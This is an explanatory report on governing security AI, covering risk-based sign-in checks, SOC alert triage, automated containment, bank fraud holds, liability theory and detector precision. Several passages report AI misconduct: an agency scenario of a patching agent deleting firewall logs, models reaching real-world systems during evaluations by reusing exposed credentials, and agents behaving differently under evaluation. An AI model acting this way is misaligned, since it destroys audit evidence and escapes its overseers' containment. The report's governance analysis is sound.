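# Governing AI in cybersecurity: threat detection, automated response, access control and fraud prevention

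## What security AI decides, and the terms needed to judge it

Cybersecurity is the work of keeping intruders out of computers, accounts and data, and of limiting the damage when one gets in. Much of this work consists of making a very large number of small judgements, such as whether a sign-in comes from an employee or a thief, or whether a customer really wants to send a payment. People cannot make these judgements fast enough, so organisations leave many of them to software. More and more of that software learns patterns from data instead of following handwritten rules, and it often acts automatically, locking an account or holding a transfer within seconds, before anyone has looked at the case.

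Governing an AI security system means deciding in advance what it may do alone and who can stop it or undo the result. The deployer, which uses the system, and the vendor, which supplies it, usually share that job. A December 2025 draft guide from NIST, the US standards institute, treats using AI for defence, protecting AI systems, and countering attackers who use AI as separate problems. The decisions discussed here all involve using AI for defence.

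### Four functions and one stolen password

The four main functions of security AI are access control, threat detection, automated response and fraud prevention. A hypothetical case shows how they are connected. An accounts clerk at a small manufacturer types her password into a fake sign-in page, and the thief who built the page uses the password immediately.

He encounters access control when he signs in. The firm's identity service, the software that checks who is signing in, considers the password along with the device, the location and the clerk's usual habits. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, for example, compares the location of the device requesting access with the location of the device approving the request. It then rates the risk as low, medium or high. According to Kaseya, a vendor whose software works alongside Microsoft's, the product flags a risk only when the credentials are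 correct, so a sign-in with the clerk's password can be flagged but a wrong guess cannot.

The deployer then sets a threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm or acts. At the clerk's firm, a high score blocks the sign-in, and a medium score triggers a step-up check, an extra proof of identity required when a sign-in or payment looks risky. The thief's laptop is new to the service and in another country, so his sign-in gets a medium score and the service requires a code from the clerk's phone. The fake page prompts her for the same code, she types it in, and the thief uses it to sign in.

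All of this takes seconds, which limits the evidence available. Microsoft runs a fast model on limited information during the sign-in and a slower one on fuller data afterward, and the slower model can clear a risk that the fast one raised. But as Microsoft points out, only a check during the sign-in can stop an intruder before he gains access, so the decision that matters most for keeping intruders out is based on the least evidence.

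The system can make two kinds of error. A false negative is an attack or fraud that the system treats as harmless, such as the thief's entry. A false positive is a harmless event, person or payment that the system treats as hostile. If the clerk had been on a business trip with a new laptop and the firm had blocked medium scores outright, she would have lost an afternoon's work. The step-up check makes that mistake less disruptive, since entering a code takes her half a minute, though some thieves get past it. The firm also has to choose what happens when the scoring service breaks down. A control that fails open lets everything through, including thieves, while one that fails closed blocks everything and locks out the whole staff.

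Threat detection monitors what people and programs do once they are inside, using the events that laptops, servers, mail systems and networks record. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which detectors turn these events into alerts and a central log system gathers and links them. The alerts go to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that investigates and responds. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, asked what prompts these teams to act. The most common answer was alerts from the software that protects laptops and servers (86%), but 77% also named reports from users, so people still catch a good deal.

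The thief next creates a mail rule that hides messages from the firm's suppliers, and a detector flags it. The SOC also learns of the odd sign-in, but only some minutes after the software judged it as it happened. According to an answer on Microsoft Q&A, the company's help forum, real-time detections take several minutes to appear in reports. Elastic, which sells log-search software, supplies a rule that collects these risky sign-ins every five minutes for analysts to compare with other evidence.

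They then have to do triage, which means deciding which alerts are real and which deserve attention first. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports upwards of 3,000 alerts a day at enterprises, with nearly half going uninvestigated in many organisations. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey for Prophet Security, which sells AI for triage, gives a median of roughly 100 a day. Firm size probably explains part of that gap, and differences in what firms count as an alert may explain more.

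The rarity of real attacks is a harder problem than volume. In one large SOC whose data Ndichu and colleagues cite, only about one in ten thousand daily alerts was linked to a real attack. The base rate is the share of all events that are hostile, and precision is the share of alarms or blocks that are correct. One in ten thousand is the precision of the detectors that raised those alerts, and it is also the base rate for whoever has to sort them. With a base rate that low, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Each one takes an analyst a few minutes, and a steady stream of them does more harm, because analysts start to suppress whole classes of alert or skim by severity. A false negative lets an attack continue, as when a thief goes on reading a clerk's mail.

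Automated response acts on a verdict, using the alert and whatever else the system knows about the account or machine. The response is usually containment, an action that stops an attack spreading, such as isolating a machine or suspending an account. Microsoft (2026) says its identity product now weighs related signals from several products together. This can raise a user from medium to high risk, and that rise can automatically trigger the deployer's access policies. In the clerk's case, neither the sign-in nor the mail rule alone would have justified suspending the account, but the system weighs them together and suspends it, which cuts off the thief's access to the mailbox.

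The people affected are the clerk and anyone who depends on her, and the harm from a false positive grows with the importance of what the system shuts off. Suspending an office account for an hour is a nuisance, but isolating the server that runs the production line stops the factory. A false negative can do as much harm or more, because the intruder moves on to other machines. Deployers therefore set operating limits, which are written and technically enforced bounds on what the AI may do, to which assets and when. This firm's limits might let the system suspend any office account at any hour but forbid it to act on the production server.

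Before he lost access to the mailbox, the thief used the clerk's address to send her colleague an invoice with altered bank details. The colleague trusts her and orders the transfer. Fraud prevention now falls to the firm's bank, a different deployer that does not know about the suspended account. The bank's model scores the payment using its details and the customer's history. European banks use AI to find anomalies such as odd amounts, frequencies and counterparties, according to the European Banking Authority's factsheet *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025). Based on the score, the bank releases, questions, holds or refuses the payment. It has to choose before the money leaves, which for an instant payment means within seconds. This payment is large and goes to an account the firm has never paid, so the bank holds it.

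Fraud is also rare. According to The Paypers, a payments news site, the EBA and the European Central Bank jointly found that fraud made up about 0.002% of the value of payments in the European Economic Area in 2024. That is one euro in 50,000, or €4.2 billion in total. The share of the number of payments may differ. Missing a fraud can cost the customer or the bank the whole sum. Holding a legitimate payment can leave a supplier unpaid or a tenant late with the rent, and the person waiting for the money may have no dealings with the bank that stopped it.

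Now suppose there was no thief. The clerk is abroad with a new laptop, she set up the mail rule herself to tidy her inbox, and the supplier really has changed banks. Much of the data would look the same, and the scores might too. Acting on evidence that looked sound, the firm would have suspended an honest employee and the bank would have held a legitimate payment.

### Scoring models, agents, and the step from advice to action

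The systems in this story are mostly scoring models. A scoring model takes a fixed set of facts about an event and returns a number or a level. A separate policy sets the action for each result. This makes the model fairly easy to examine, because the deployer can run last year's sign-ins through it and count the mistakes at each threshold.

A language-model agent is a system built around a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with access to tools and some freedom to choose its next step. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such agents with classical monitoring, which checks a preset stream of data against fixed thresholds and rules. An agent keeps track of context across events. When something looks wrong, it can widen the search to related users and machines, fetch more logs, and start containment in near real time. Given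 the alert about the clerk, an agent might check her calendar for a trip, look for other sign-ins from the same address, and write up its conclusion. Its steps can change from case to case, which makes it useful but also harder to predict and audit. The survey sorts AI systems into five levels of autonomy and rates the security risk higher as the level rises.

Whether a security AI system acts or only advises depends on its permissions, not on whether it is an agent or a scoring model. A crude scoring model acts if its score automatically locks accounts, while even a very capable agent only advises if all it can do is write a memo to an analyst.

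Advice can also cause harm. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict with less checking than one otherwise would, and a long queue gives an analyst a strong incentive to do so. Some advice also has the effect of a decision. Ndichu and colleagues describe filters that remove probably harmless alerts before analysts see them. Dropping an alert locks nobody out, but if the alert was real, the filter has produced a false negative that no person had a chance to catch.

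### Where people come in

A person can oversee an automated action before, during or after it. With approval beforehand, the system proposes suspending the clerk's account and waits for an analyst to agree, while the thief keeps access to the mailbox. With supervision during the action, the system suspends the account at once, and an analyst who is watching can reverse it. With review afterwards, someone looks at the case the next morning or when the clerk complains.

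The value of supervision depends largely on override latency, the time a qualified person needs to notice, understand and stop or reverse an action. If the clerk is innocent, she might spend ten minutes working out that the fault is not hers before she rings the help desk. The analyst on call then has to find the alert, see why several weak signals added up to a high score, and confirm that the caller is really the clerk. That could easily take an hour, while the suspension took a few seconds. An hour's delay is tolerable for one office account but would not be for the production server.

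Prior controls are the limits, tests and approvals in place before the system acts. They include approval of a single act, the ban on touching the production server, and the choice between failing open and failing closed. They also include the staged release, in which the vendor or deployer sends an update to a small share of systems first and widens it only if nothing breaks. After-the-fact review covers the audits, appeals, investigations and liability that begin once the system has acted. For the clerk, it would mean a restored account and perhaps a changed threshold, so that she is less likely to lose access on her next trip.

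### How far adoption had gone by 2026

Most security teams now use AI in some form, but far fewer have made it part of how they work. Crowley's survey for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, drew 444 responses from people in security operations. Of these, 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, and 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. The other users are mostly individual analysts using tools on their own. SANS asked a different sample of 536 practitioners about AI in particular, and Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, reports that active use in security strategy rose from 50% in 2025 to 78%. Among the users, 27% call their deployment mature, 11% mission-critical and 7% fully autonomous. These three groups make up about 35% of all respondents.

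These surveys are more independent than a vendor's, but not fully independent. SANS Institute (2026) lists Microsoft, Google and a dozen other companies as sponsors of the AI survey, and Bromiley works at Prophet Security. Prophet's own survey, presented by Kohgadai, found that 40% of 250 respondents run AI in their SOC and another 56% are evaluating or piloting it. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells in the same market. It found that 39% use AI in full production and 39% use it for autonomous investigations. Although the questions and samples differ, the results are similar. Roughly a third to two-fifths of security teams rely on AI in daily operations, and about twice as many use it in some way.

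Finance is further along. The EBA found 92% of EU banks deploying AI. Fraud detection leads among risk and compliance uses worldwide, according to Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, with 58% of firms at the pilot stage or beyond. For the UK, DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results of the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the responding firms, 86% use AI. The 105 that answered the detailed questions about agents gave these figures:

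| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

No more than 9% of respondents expected to use agents for tasks such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. AI may still interfere with payments often, because the question covered only agents, and a scoring model that holds a transfer need not be one. Adoption surveys also count firms, so a bank whose model stops thousands of payments a day counts the same as one trying out a chatbot.

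Practitioners' trust in security AI is uneven. In Bromiley's sample, 39% named automated incident response as a use of AI. Significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats were reported by 63%, up from 45% a year earlier, and about two-thirds said an AI tool had pointed their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past twelve months. While 37% had confidence in AI to make incident response decisions without a human, only 30% had confidence in it to confirm that a threat is real, even though a sound response depends on that confirmation.

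## Why review after the event comes too late

A firm that doubts its AI system's judgement, as many of the practitioners in these surveys do, can still let the system act and review its decisions afterwards. Organisations supervise many fast decision-makers this way, and it works when mistakes can be found and corrected. The argument that this is not enough for security AI has three premises, which concern speed, uncertainty and risk. First, the harm is often complete before anyone can review the decision. Second, many errors never become visible. Third, some harms cannot be undone, and one fault can cause harm everywhere at once.

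### Speed, uncertainty and risk

If a thief sends a false invoice from an accounts clerk's mailbox and the bank's model releases the payment, the money arrives within seconds and the thief can move it on almost immediately. A review the next morning can establish what happened, but the money has probably gone. If a system wrongly suspends the clerk's account, she loses working time until someone restores it, so a review after an hour still saves the rest of her day. Review after the event is therefore more likely to come too late when a system wrongly allows something than when it wrongly blocks something, unless the block itself does immediate damage, as when isolating a server halts a production line.

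Errors stay hidden mainly because the people who profit from them keep quiet. A clerk calls the help desk when the firm locks her out by mistake, but a thief who gets through does not report the error. Similarly, a bank that refuses a payment may never learn whether the payment was honest. When a filter dismisses an alert, nobody opens a case, so an auditor finds nothing in the files. He could sample the dismissed alerts, but finding a missed attack could take years. Suppose one alert in 10,000 points to a real attack, as in the security operations center that Ndichu and colleagues cite, and the filter catches nine out of ten of those. About one dismissed alert in 100,000 is then a missed attack. At five minutes per alert, an analyst would need more than 8,000 hours on average, or over four working years, to find one.

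Language-model agents make the record harder to use. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from five countries warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, so mistakes go unnoticed. Long chains of delegation between agents can hide the cause of an action. The same instruction can also produce different actions on different occasions, so an investigator cannot rely on running the case again. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs software patches has permission to write almost anywhere. An insider asks it to apply a patch and tidy up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying evidence that a later review would have needed.

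The third premise is that the loss can be large. Nobody can recall a customer database once a thief has copied it. Two analysts with the same training will misjudge different alerts on different days, whereas a model tends to repeat the same mistake wherever the same conditions arise. An analyst who wrongly isolates a laptop inconveniences one colleague, but a faulty model update could isolate ten thousand laptops in the same minute. Hurried fixes can do similar damage. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) links the outages of November 2026 partly to mass patching.

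Mistakes that are serious, hard to see or immediate are usually manageable unless they are all three. A spam filter decides instantly and makes mistakes that nobody notices, but losing a newsletter does little harm. A fuse acts quickly to protect an expensive building, but engineers know when it will blow, and everybody notices when the lights go out. A company choosing a new payroll system faces uncertainty and a costly failure, but it has months to ask questions and can run the old system alongside the new one. When all three features are present, later review can do little, because the reviewer may not know that there is anything to review, and the first error may already be the worst.

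Much of what security AI does doesn't meet all three conditions. A step-up check, for example, is fast and often unnecessary, but it takes the clerk only half a minute. The argument applies fully to a smaller set of decisions, such as isolating important servers, releasing large payments and changing a model everywhere at once. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggests similar criteria for judging automation: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Predictability corresponds to the uncertainty premise, and the other four concern how bad a mistake could get.

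### How fast attackers move

The best-known figures on attack speed come from CrowdStrike (2026), a large security company. It reports that average breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from first access to another system in the network, fell to 29 minutes in criminal intrusions in 2025. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike says the average breakout was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in that year. In one intrusion, the attacker began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

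These figures cover attacks for money, not espionage by states. An intrusion that never spreads has no breakout time, so the average includes only those that spread. Breakout time is also an indirect measure of harm. An intruder who has reached a second machine may still be hours away from encrypting anything, while one who starts copying data after four minutes may not need a second machine. The average is best read as one well-placed firm's experience, because CrowdStrike draws on the work of its own investigators. The firm also sells the fast, automated defences that a 29-minute average makes attractive. It says AI has sped up attackers, but its announcement does not compare intrusions that used AI with those that did not.

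In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC judges it highly likely that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, but unlikely that it will change their goals. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers had taken over software built for testing defences and combined it with cheap open models. The resulting tools work faster and search more thoroughly than a human attacker, and they learn immediately from failed attempts.

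Johnson describes an attack of this kind on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and told a model to find a way in, with hardly any further instruction. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw. That search happens before breakout time starts, so AI shortens a part of the attack that CrowdStrike's average doesn't include. The NCSC believes attackers with AI can already cut reconnaissance and the search for weaknesses from weeks to minutes, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*.

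The evidence for a rise in actual attacks is recent. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the flood of newly discovered vulnerabilities, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later the agency said the rise had begun.

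In its November statement, the NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses under attack was new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attack tools are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, at least until somebody builds a stealthier one. For many firms, patching old software and deleting forgotten access keys would be a better first step than letting an AI system isolate machines on its own, though a firm that looks only at the 27-second record might conclude otherwise. Neither measure carries the risk of an automated system wrongly shutting down the business in the middle of the night.

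### How often an approval arrives too late

Some firms will still want a person to approve each containment, and they need to know roughly how often the approval will come after the intruder has spread. Under a simple model in which breakout times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 29 minutes, the chance that an intruder has spread within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/29). This model assumes that an intruder who has not yet spread has the same chance of doing so in the next minute, however long they have been inside. An approval that takes 5 minutes then comes too late in about 16% of cases, one that takes 15 minutes in about 40%, and one that takes an hour in about 87%.

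The weakness is the assumption that breakout times follow an exponential distribution. The average and the record don't show how the other times are distributed, and the record itself fits the model badly. Under the model, about 1.5% of intruders, or one in 65, would break out within 27 seconds. CrowdStrike tracks more than 280 named adversaries and has presumably timed far more than 65 intrusions, so it should have seen some much faster breakouts. The model therefore probably predicts too many near-instant breakouts. But for approvals that take several minutes, it could underestimate how many intruders break out first, because a few very slow intrusions can raise the average even when many are quick.

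The table shows how much this matters by comparing three distributions with the same 29-minute mean. The second column uses the exponential model. The third uses a gamma distribution with shape 2, in which times cluster closer to the average. The fourth uses a lognormal distribution, in which half of all intruders break out within 10 minutes while a few take many hours.

| Approval arrives after | Too late, exponential | Too late, clustered | Too late, many quick and a few slow |
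|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 16% | 5% | 32% |
| 15 minutes | 40% | 28% | 61% |
| 60 minutes | 87% | 92% | 89% |

When approval takes an hour, roughly nine approvals in ten come too late, almost regardless of the assumption. When it takes five minutes, the share that come too late ranges from one in twenty to almost one in three, depending on the assumption. A firm that pays for a round-the-clock team to give quick approvals should therefore check its own incident history before relying on them.

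Response time also runs from the intruder's first access, before the analyst knows about it. If the detector takes ten minutes to raise an alert, an approval that takes five minutes comes fifteen minutes after that access, and under the exponential model the share of late approvals rises from 16% to 40%. A late approval still helps, because stopping an intruder at two machines is much better than letting him reach two hundred.

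Prior controls don't solve the whole problem, because approving each act in advance is a prior control and the speed of an attack undermines it almost as badly as it undermines review the next morning. The controls that still work are limits the firm set before the attack, such as which accounts the system may suspend, which servers it may never touch and how many machines it may isolate in an hour. They work because applying them takes almost no time.

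Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, nevertheless wants a human to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. Martin reports his argument that an attacker's software gets a clear signal when an exploit works, while an automated defender has no equally clear signal and often cannot tell whether it has helped. Defenders also act on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. Chismon adds that, to some board members, a botched defence that knocks out the company's IT would look much like an attack, except that they could confront the person responsible.

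Chismon is right about the danger, but going by the figures above, the person he wants involved will often act too late. Firms can only partly solve this problem by deciding in advance which actions cause little enough disruption, and are easy enough to reverse, for the system to take alone. For other actions, they have to accept that waiting for a person will sometimes let an attack spread.

### What liability and hindsight do well

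After-the-fact review can still encourage care in advance, however fast a system acts, because a vendor that expects to be held liable for damage has a reason to prevent it.

The economist Steven Shavell modelled when this incentive is strong enough in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), a working paper whose final version appeared in 1984. In the model, a party spends x on care, which lowers p(x), the probability of an accident that would do harm h. The socially optimal x minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But the party expects to pay less than p(x)h in damages, because victims sue only with probability q and it cannot pay more than its assets, y. It therefore minimises x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), and takes only as much care as would be optimal if the harm were q · min(h, y).

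In a hypothetical case, a vendor with €50 million in assets sells a containment product that could do €1 billion of damage, and there is an even chance that the victims would sue. The vendor acts as if the possible harm were €25 million, half the €50 million it could lose. If spending x million euros on care reduces the probability of an accident to 1/(1 + x), the vendor spends €4 million and leaves a 20% chance of an accident. The best amount for society is about €31 million, which leaves a chance of about 3%.

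In Shavell's model, regulation binds even parties who would escape a lawsuit, but the regulator knows only the average risk and has to set one standard for everyone. That standard is too strict for safe parties and too lax for dangerous ones. Regulation does better than liability when suits are unlikely, when assets are small compared with the harm, or when the parties are much alike. Liability alone is best when suits are certain and assets cover the full harm. Between these extremes, it is best to use both. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would under regulation alone, because the threat of a suit leads riskier parties to take more care than the standard requires.

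Security AI resembles the cases where liability is a weak deterrent. Uncertainty lowers q, the chance that victims sue. Shavell gives two reasons they might not: the harm may be hard to trace to its source, or it may be spread thinly over many people. A wrongly dismissed alert is hard to trace, and ten thousand employees who each lose an afternoon are unlikely to go to court. Risk raises the harm, h, far above the vendor's assets, y, since a fault that hits all of a vendor's customers at once can cost more than the vendor owns. The three-premise argument is right that review cannot stop a harm in progress, but speed does not appear in the formula, and liability is weakened as a deterrent by hidden errors and very large losses.

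Regulators also lack information that firms have. The clerk's employer knows which of its servers runs the production line, but no official does. A rule requiring human approval for every isolation would be too strict for the firm's office laptops and perhaps too loose for a hospital. Shavell uses "regulation" to mean a public standard, whereas deployers mostly set their own operating limits, and a deployer that expects to answer for damage has a reason to set them well. But in an extension of the model, the regulator knows something about the risk that the parties do not, and can correct them when they underestimate it. Cyber agencies are often in that position because they see attacks on many organisations, while a single firm may still be preparing for last year's attacks.

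In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) adds administrative costs to the comparison and concludes that liability suits the typical accident, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints. By that reasoning, compensation is a reasonable remedy for a clerk who loses an afternoon of work, but a system that can shut down a hospital's network needs rules before it causes harm.

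Courts also make mistakes. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue that these mistakes make lawsuits unpredictable and deter firms from useful activity, so setting some safety standards in advance can be worthwhile. A judge deciding two years later whether a risk score of 0.7 justified isolating a server could easily be wrong. A vendor that fears such a ruling might disable a feature that would have stopped real attacks.

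Incidents also reveal problems that testing missed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners concede that unpredictable behaviour makes it difficult to assess the risks of agents fully before deployment, and that agents may behave differently during evaluation. Martin notes that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Evaluation is itself a control applied in advance, and these gaps in containment became clear only through the incidents. Such lessons may become outdated, though. Threat analysts told Johnson that attackers increasingly build new malware for each target, which makes past attacks a less reliable guide to future ones.

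Rules set in advance can slow a firm's response. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC told organisations on 1 December 2026 to reassess their risk and to patch within hours, after two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. A firm whose rules require two weeks of sign-offs for every change cannot follow that advice.

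Rules can also be wrong. The manufacturer's ban on touching the production server prevents a mistaken shutdown, but it also prevents automatic containment of an intruder who reaches the server. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. One of those partners, the NCSC, is also planning a national defence system in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses across critical infrastructure. Chismon acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defence safe enough, so limiting agents to low-risk tasks may be right for now. Any decision about how far to change that limit will have to draw on experience with real incidents.

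### Which jobs belong before the event and which after

Controls set before the system acts must block irreversible actions, limit how many machines or customers one fault can affect, and specify what happens if no analyst responds in time. Supervision during the action suits harm that builds up gradually, such as the harm from a lockout, if an override can take effect soon enough to prevent most of it.

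Review after the event can do the jobs that depend on knowing what happened, such as restoring the clerk's account, finding the threshold that was wrong and making a careless vendor pay, which gives other vendors a reason to be careful. But it needs skilled people, who may be busy. In December 2026 some security companies were turning away would-be clients because they could not handle the rise in attacks, according to *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026), though other companies disputed this.

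Review also depends on preparation. If the patching agent can delete the firewall logs, the investigator has little to read. The help desk also cannot reverse an isolation quickly if nobody planned how to do it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend running agents without write access to logs and designing in auditing and reversibility from the start. Greenberg reports in *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* that, under NCSC guidance, an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain what it does.

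## Measuring how often a threat detector is wrong

A firm that lets security AI act alone needs to know how often it will miss attacks and how often it will raise false alarms. Missed attacks are much harder to count because they tend to stay hidden, and vendors and researchers often publish figures that include little information about them.

### How an event becomes an alert

The oldest kind of detector looks for known patterns. An analyst writes a rule, such as one that raises an alert when a new mail rule hides suppliers' messages, and the software checks every event against it. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* that early SOCs relied heavily on such rules, which did poorly against attacks nobody had seen before. Broader rules may catch more, but *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network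 detection rules, found that rules matching a general characteristic of malicious behaviour cause significantly more work for analysts. So do rules that don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones.

Learned classification replaces handwritten rules with a model trained on past events that people have labelled hostile or harmless. The model can detect combinations that no analyst would think to write down, but it also learns any mistakes in the labels. Ndichu and colleagues surveyed 87 core studies of alert screening and found that ensembles of decision trees are a common choice. Deep neural networks offer little advantage over them unless the data include sequences or webs of related events.

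Anomaly detection needs no examples of attacks. The software models the normal behavior of a person or machine and gives a high score to anything that departs from it. It can therefore catch a new kind of attack, but it will also flag an accounts clerk who goes abroad with a new laptop.

Classifiers and anomaly detectors usually produce a score, which the deployer has to turn into a decision. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a standard rule. If the score is the probability that an event is hostile, the deployer should raise an alarm whenever it reaches C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP is the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. When a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. A score that justifies an alert taking five minutes of an analyst's time may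 not justify isolating the server that runs the production line, which should have a much higher threshold.

The rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about one in five of the events scored 0.2 are hostile. Calibration depends on how common attacks are in the data. Suppose a developer calibrates a model on a set in which half the events are attacks. A score of 0.9 is then nine times as common among attacks as among harmless events. If a deployer uses the model on live traffic where one event in 10,000 is hostile, an event scored 0.9 has only about a 0.09% chance of being an attack.

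### Why most alarms are false

The precision of a detector depends on the base rate, b, and on two properties of the detector itself. The detection rate, d, is the share of hostile events that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless events that do. Out of N events, bN are hostile, and they produce bdN true alarms. The other (1 − b)N events are harmless and produce (1 − b)fN false alarms. Precision is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms, so N cancels out:

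precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a firm records 10 million events a day, of which 100 are hostile. Its detector catches 99% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so its precision is about 1%. The table shows the effect of lowering the false-positive rate while everything else stays the same.

| Harmless events wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Precision |
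|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 91% |

Improving the detection rate barely helps. A detector that caught every attack but kept the original 0.1% false-positive rate would still have a precision of about 1%, because harmless events outnumber hostile ones by almost 100,000 to one.

This argument goes back to Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), which imagines a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that catches every intrusion can wrongly flag only about one harmless record in 100,000. At the same false-positive rate but a more realistic detection rate of 70%, only about 58% of alarms are real.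 Axelsson thought that a low share of real alarms would quickly lead the person on duty to ignore them all, and he doubted that detectors could reach such a low false-positive rate while still catching at least half of the attacks.

The same arithmetic makes some popular measures useless. In the 10-million-event example, the detector is right about 99.9% of events, but a detector that never raises an alarm would be right about 99.999%. Rapid7 (2025), a security vendor, advertises a 99.93% "benign alert closure rate" for its AI triage. If that is the share of closed alerts that were harmless, a system that closed every alert would score 99.99% in a SOC where one alert in 10,000 is real. If it is the share of harmless alerts that the system closes, it doesn't measure how many real attacks the system also closes. A buyer should ask for the detection rate, the false-positive rate and the base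 rate of the test data, and can use them to work out precision for any other base rate.

Precision can also change while the detector stays the same. If attacks triple, as they might during a wave of AI-assisted intrusions, precision in the example rises from 1% to about 3%. A manager who saw only the monthly precision figure might wrongly credit the vendor with improving the detector.

It is also difficult to decide what counts as a false alarm. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, whose SOC is the one mentioned earlier, where about one alert in 10,000 was linked to a real attack. At least 27% of the alerts came from attacks that failed. Another 49% were benign triggers, in which the rule correctly matched suspicious activity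 that turned out to be legitimate. The precision of these alerts is at least 27% if failed attacks count as hostile, and 0.01% if only successful ones count. A firm deciding whether to block an address might reasonably use the first figure, but a firm deciding whether to isolate a server needs the second, because a failed attack gives it nothing to contain.

A low base rate makes high precision hard to achieve, but not impossible. One way to raise precision is to check each alarm with a second system. If that system re-examines the 10,099 alarms in the example and passes on 97% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones, about 96 real alarms and 100 false ones remain. Precision rises from 1% to 49%, but the second system dismisses three real attacks a day that the first had caught. This works only if the second system uses different evidence. If both systems react to the clerk's new laptop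 and foreign address, the second will repeat the first one's mistake.

Some real systems have done much better than Axelsson expected. Roelofs (2024) tested a model that combines many weak alerts. At a company with more than 50,000 employees, it found all 592 attacks with only two false positives. A survey by Ndichu and colleagues lists a 2021 system that caught 99.6% of highly critical alerts in a working SOC and wrongly flagged only one harmless alert in 100,000. One of the survey's authors helped develop that system. Each result comes from a single organisation, and the 592 attacks can include only those that somebody had already identified.

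### Testing before launch

A vendor's test results come from the vendor's data, so the deployer needs to run its own test. The test data should come from a later period than the training data. If a developer instead tests on a random tenth of a year's events and trains on the rest, the model may be trained on some traces of a June attack and tested on others from the same week. Research cited by Ndichu and colleagues shows that ignoring the order of events inflates scores. Training on January to August and testing on September to December is closer to the real task, and comparing the September and December results shows how quickly the model goes out of date.

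The test should also use the deployer's own traffic. According to Ndichu and colleagues, models trained in one SOC consistently fail to generalise to others, partly because they learn local quirks. If one machine in the training data regularly scans the network for legitimate reasons, a model may learn that this machine is always harmless. That is useless to a firm without the machine, and dangerous to a firm where a different machine has the same name. Axelsson made a related complaint in 1999, that the developers of the systems in a leading evaluation had seen training data very similar to the test data, so their low false-alarm rates proved little.

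A silent trial is the closest test to live use. The system receives live events and records what it would have done, without acting on them. The firm can then count how many user accounts the system would have suspended, and see whose they were. At the clerk's firm, a trial that covered only the first half of the month would miss the rush of unusual payments and late sign-ins when the books close. A good trial runs through a month end, and preferably a holiday and a software upgrade.

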